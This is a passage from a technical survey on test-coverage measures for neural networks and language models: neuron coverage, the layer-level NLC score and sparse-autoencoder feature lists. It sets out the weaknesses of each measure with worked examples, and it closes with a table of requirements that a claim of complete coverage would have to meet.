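More than one of these could be true. The researchers could also plant faults that appear only when two features are on together. Coverage of single neurons should then do poorly in both networks, as it did for the email filter. None of the studies above made these comparisons, so they don't show how much of the weakness is due to distributed representations.

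### What neuron coverage is still useful for

Coverage can help testers notice unusual inputs. Boundary coverage and strong activation coverage are the most natural choices because they record when a neuron leaves the range it had on the training data. In Ren and colleagues' first experiment, boundary coverage rose by about 20 percentage points when they added altered texts, whether or not the model got them wrong. So a new activation outside the usual range is a reason to look at an input, but someone still has to check whether the model's answer is right.

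A related use is to decide which tests to run first when running them or checking their answers is expensive. Zhou and colleagues measured how much each query added to the neuron coverage of the 1,500 ordinary ones. They gave priority to queries that added more than the average paraphrase and treated the rest as redundant. The results for 500 paraphrases and 500 jailbreaks were:

| Model | Paraphrases marked as redundant | Jailbreaks given priority |
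|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 91.6% | 77.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 83.4% | 97.8% |
| Pythia-12B | 72.6% | 94.6% |

These figures are high enough to be useful for sorting a large collection of queries. The task favored coverage, though, because the redundant queries closely copied ones already in the set and the others were strikingly different. Coverage might do much worse at picking out which ordinary questions of similar style a model will get wrong. *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (2025) found that some coverage measures are useful indicators of how comprehensive a test set is but are not robust enough.

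Testers who order their tests this way should update the coverage after each one. Two nearly identical jailbreaks can both look new compared with ordinary queries, but once the first has run, the second may add almost no coverage. Testers should also run some randomly chosen tests early, since a model can make mistakes on familiar-looking inputs that activate no new neurons.

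## Would counting features or whole layers solve the problem?

Counting features or scoring whole layers would fix some faults of neuron coverage, but neither would make "100% covered" mean that the tests have exercised everything a network does. The main score for whole layers has no maximum, so 100% coverage is undefined. A tester could tick off a list of learned features, but the list depends on how the tool that produced it was trained, and it leaves out combinations of features.

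*Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) defines a coverage criterion as a way of dividing a network into units plus a rule for scoring them. Neuron coverage uses neurons as its units and a threshold as its rule. A tester who suspects that the neuron is the wrong unit can try the layer, which is larger, or the feature, which is closer to what the network represents.

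### One score for a whole layer

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang argue that the smallest unit worth measuring is a layer. The neurons in a layer process the input together, and their activations are often correlated, so a single neuron is not an independent unit in the way a line of code is.

To illustrate this, they extended the same small network in three ways and trained each version on handwritten digits. The first version generated random digits, the second generated a requested digit, and the third classified digits. When they plotted the activations of two neurons against each other, different digits formed separate groups in the first and third versions but were mixed together in the second, even though the activations could cover a similar range. A criterion based only on each neuron's range would miss this difference.

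Their alternative, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), measures how much the activations in a layer vary and how much they vary together. A neuron's variance is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their distances from their means, which is positive if the neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. For a layer with m neurons,

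NLC = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

where cov(i, i) is the variance of neuron i. The score for the network is the sum over its layers, and the tester doesn't have to choose a threshold.

NLC did well in their experiments. They compared 17,500 different film reviews with word-shuffled copies of just 100 reviews. On NLC, the different reviews scored 1,280, while 17,500 shuffled copies scored 11 and 175,000 scored 133. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75, by contrast, was highest for the 175,000 copies. NLC was also useful for generating tests. An image classifier misclassified 8,716 of 10,000 photographs altered using NLC as a guide, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 altered at random.

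### More tests, lower score

Kim and colleagues found that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The mean is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Two more tests, with activations of +5 and −5, lower the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The score drops by more than a third, even though the old tests are still in the suite and the new ones may be useful.

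Yuan and colleagues had anticipated such drops and updated the score only when doing so would raise it. The result therefore depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the other two tests don't count. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and ends at 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images for three classifiers 20 times on each of two datasets. The lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest for the same network and images.

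NLC has a similar problem on the earlier layer of four neurons, where each of six features turns on a different pair. Testing the features on {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives an NLC of 0.25. Adding the feature on {1, 3}, the only one that makes the system act, lowers it to 0.17, and testing all six lowers it to 0.125. The first two tests score higher because neurons 1 and 2 turn on and off together, as do neurons 3 and 4, and strong correlations raise NLC. Testing more features weakens these correlations. If the score could only rise, it would stay at 0.25 even after the tester found the feature that makes the system act.

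NLC also has no upper limit, because activations can always spread further apart. Yuan and colleagues do not try to define a maximum and advise pushing the score as high as possible, so developers have no stopping point.

Removing the threshold doesn't solve the problem of scale either. Rescaling a ReLU neuron so that its activation doubles leaves the network's output unchanged but quadruples the neuron's variance. Layers also differ in scale. In the networks that Kim and colleagues tested, the last layer contributed over 89% of the total, so the score barely reflected the others. They recommend reporting each layer separately, although one test set may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others.

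### A checklist or the joint structure

Adding up the covariances also discards much of the joint structure that NLC is meant to capture. Kim and colleagues give an example with three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In one case, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, and so do neurons 2 and 3. In the other, only neurons 1 and 3 are correlated, with a covariance of 2. NLC is 16/9, or about 1.78, in both cases.

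They suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which is 56 in the first case and 48 in the second. But for a single neuron the determinant is the variance, so it would also fall from 100 to 62.5 in their other example. The determinant is also zero whenever there are no more tests than neurons.

Thresholds and NLC therefore have opposite weaknesses. A threshold makes each neuron one item to cover, so the total is known and more tests can't lower coverage, but the result doesn't record which neurons were active together. NLC keeps some of that information but has no fixed list of items to cover.

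A tester can turn a continuous measure into a checklist by dividing its range into sections, but this requires an upper limit, which caused problems for surprise coverage. Kim and colleagues also mention measures based on volume. For example, a tester could measure the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains all the activations so far. More tests could never reduce this volume, and their order would not affect it. But a new combination of activations inside the shape would not increase the volume, and the tester would still need to know how large the shape could become.

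### A list of features to tick off

A sparse autoencoder provides a checklist whose items are meant to be the network's features. It has two parts. The encoder takes a layer's activations x and computes a strength fᵢ for each feature on its list, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds up the results:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

where b is a constant vector. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping the number of active features small, often by minimizing

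‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a penalty on active features)

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, where activations have 768 dimensions. The autoencoders had from 768 to 98,304 features each, with an average of 35 to 44 active at a time.

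A tester could count a feature as covered once its strength exceeds a threshold on any test. In the layer of four neurons, a perfect list would have six features, and the tests on {1, 2} and {3, 4} would cover two of them. Coverage would be 33% instead of 100%, and the tester would know that the feature on {1, 3} was untested.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use a measure like this to choose training data. They start with a large collection of relevant text and record which features it activates, taking each feature's highest strength in a text. A language model then picks out the features that matter for the task. For detecting toxic messages, for example, it kept a feature for questions about robbery and dropped one for the word "According". Feature activation coverage is

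number of relevant features active in the new data / number active in the large collection

(As printed, this ratio could exceed 100%, because the new data might activate relevant features that the collection does not.) Finally, they generate examples for the missing features.

Across several training sets for toxicity detection, feature coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with the trained model's performance. Training set size does not seem to explain this, because even with the number of generated examples fixed at 200, performance rose as the examples covered more of the missing features.

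This is good evidence that feature coverage is useful for choosing training data. Testing is different because a training example can improve how a model handles similar inputs, while a test checks only one input. The measure also needs a threshold, and a score of 100% means only that the new data matches the collection, so a feature that the collection never activates does not count as missing.

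### The list depends on the autoencoder

Leask and colleagues illustrate how an autoencoder's size can change which features it learns. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each color and one for each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, because a blue square then activates one feature instead of two.

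Testing a red circle, a green square and a blue triangle covers all six features on the short list but only three of the nine on the long one, so coverage is either 100% or 33%, depending on the list. The longer list is more useful because it shows which combinations are untested, but a tester who wants a high score could choose the shorter one.

Real lists differ in similar ways. A feature for Einstein in one large list could be broken down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger lists also contain features that smaller ones lack. Of the 1,536 features in one list, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the list of 768. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible features and recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

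The size of the feature list can change a coverage score considerably. Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, used passages from Wikipedia as reference prompts for GPT-2. The prompts activated 71.9% of a list of 32,000 features (about 23,000) but only 39.1% of a list of 128,000 (about 50,000).

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that an autoencoder also cannot reliably recover concepts that are absent or very rare in the text it was trained on. A tester looking for unusual failures may therefore need the features most likely to be missing from the list.

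### What the list leaves out

Even a very long list of features leaves part of the activations unexplained. When Leask and colleagues increased the list from 768 to 98,304 features, the average squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. The last doubling reduced it by only about 6%.

The effect on the model's predictions was smaller. Replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction from the largest list caused about 2% of the damage that setting them all to zero would cause. But setting a whole layer to zero is so destructive that 2% of the damage could still matter. A tester also cannot mark behavior as covered if it depends on something outside the list.

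Interference can hide features that are on the list. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyzed a simplified autoencoder and found that it generally cannot recover all the true features unless they are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, two features have opposite directions and strengths of 1 and 0.8. Their sum equals the first feature alone at a strength of 0.2, so the autoencoder outputs 0.2 for the first and 0 for the second. At a threshold of 0.5, the tester would tick off neither feature, although both were strongly present.

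### Features that stay off when they should be on

A feature's description usually comes from texts that activate it, but similar texts may not activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asked for ten more like them. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it.

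Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, most did well, but 82 responded to at most half of the new texts and 23 to at most a fifth. The new texts do not seem to have caused these failures. Human raters judged that 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature were indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. The true share of unreliable features could be higher or lower, because the researchers excluded rare features and those that depend on a long context.

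Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for lists of about 65,000 features, but only between 0.85 and 0.87 for lists of about a million. A tester who chooses a longer list to include more concepts therefore gets less reliable ticks.

If a feature has a sensitivity of 0.5 and its misses are random, five suitable tests have a 97% chance of activating it at least once. But some misses are systematic. Tian and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" stays off because a more specific one such as "algebra" is on. More tests about algebra would not activate "math". Low coverage is then less informative, because a feature can stay off even when the tests include its concept.

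Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, checked this in a toy network with 22 known features. Every feature had a close match in the autoencoder's list, but some matches never became active when the feature was present. This happened with 2 of the 22 matches in a well-trained autoencoder and 17 in a poor one.

The failures in the well-trained autoencoder came from pairs of features with opposite directions. Bal counted a direction and its opposite as equally good matches, but an autoencoder's features can only have positive strengths. The same item could therefore match both features in a pair while responding to only one. To verify a checklist, a tester needs to compare directions and also check that each item responds to the right inputs.

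### Readable features from random networks

A list of features can also look convincing without describing anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described the features and then used its descriptions to judge where each feature was active. In many cases, especially with larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The autoencoders also often reconstructed the activations of both with similar accuracy.

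In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract, while features in the random copies mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A feature that responds only to "According" is easy to describe, but a network that has learned nothing can still have one, because the word is already in the input.

These results mean that a tester cannot use high interpretability scores as proof of a good checklist, though they do not show that the features found in trained models are artifacts. If most items on a list detect single words, tests may cover 95% of it just because their inputs contain many different words. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing autoencoders for trained models with ones for random networks, which would help a tester judge how much of the list reflects learning.

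### Combinations on a perfect list

Even if researchers solved all these problems and produced a perfect list of features, tests could cover every feature and still miss combinations of them. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main job, the neurons themselves might come close to being such a list, with no list size to choose and nothing left unexplained. But the email filter had a perfect list of four features, and two tests could still cover all four without combining urgent language with a request for money.

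One of the GPT-2 autoencoders has 24,576 features, of which about 43 are active at a time. The 24,576 features form about 302 million pairs, and each token activates about 900 of those pairs. If no pair repeated, about 330,000 tokens could cover them all. In real text, common pairs would repeat constantly and rare ones would hardly ever appear. An average feature is active on about 0.17% of tokens, so two independent features with that frequency would both be active on about three tokens in a million.

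As with pairs of neurons, many of these pairs probably don't affect the output, but the list does not show which ones do.

### What a claim of completeness would require

A measure has to meet several conditions before a full score could support the claim that tests have exercised everything a network does:

| Requirement | Neuron coverage | NLC | Feature coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tests never lower the score, and their order does not matter | yes | no | yes |
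| The maximum is known | yes | no | yes, for a given list |
| The score does not depend on arbitrary scales or list sizes | only with suitable thresholds | no | no |
| The units account for all of a layer's activations | yes | yes | no |
| Covering a unit shows that the tests included a particular property | for some neurons | no | for some features |
| The score includes every combination that matters | no | no, only a sum over pairs | no |
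| Inputs that cover the same unit all pass or all fail | no | does not apply | no |

The requirement in the last row, which Hamlet and Taylor called homogeneity, is the hardest to meet. A feature for French text may be active in thousands of prompts, and the model may answer only some of them correctly. As with ordinary programs, a tester could divide these prompts into homogeneous classes only if they already knew where the model fails.

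Testers could instead take the list from outside the network. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) starts with the written requirements in a prompt and checks which of them a set of tests covers. It measures how surprising a test is to a language model, then emphasizes one requirement and measures again. If the surprise falls by more than a chosen amount, that requirement counts as covered.

A list of requirements has a known number of items, and the tester can explain what each one means. Combinations can still go untested, since separate tests could cover "children pay 6 less" and "everyone pays 5 less at the weekend" without pricing a child's weekend ticket. Testing against the list also cannot reveal behavior that nobody asked for. Aviation testers use code coverage to find such behavior, but doing the same for a neural network would still require a reliable list of what is inside it.
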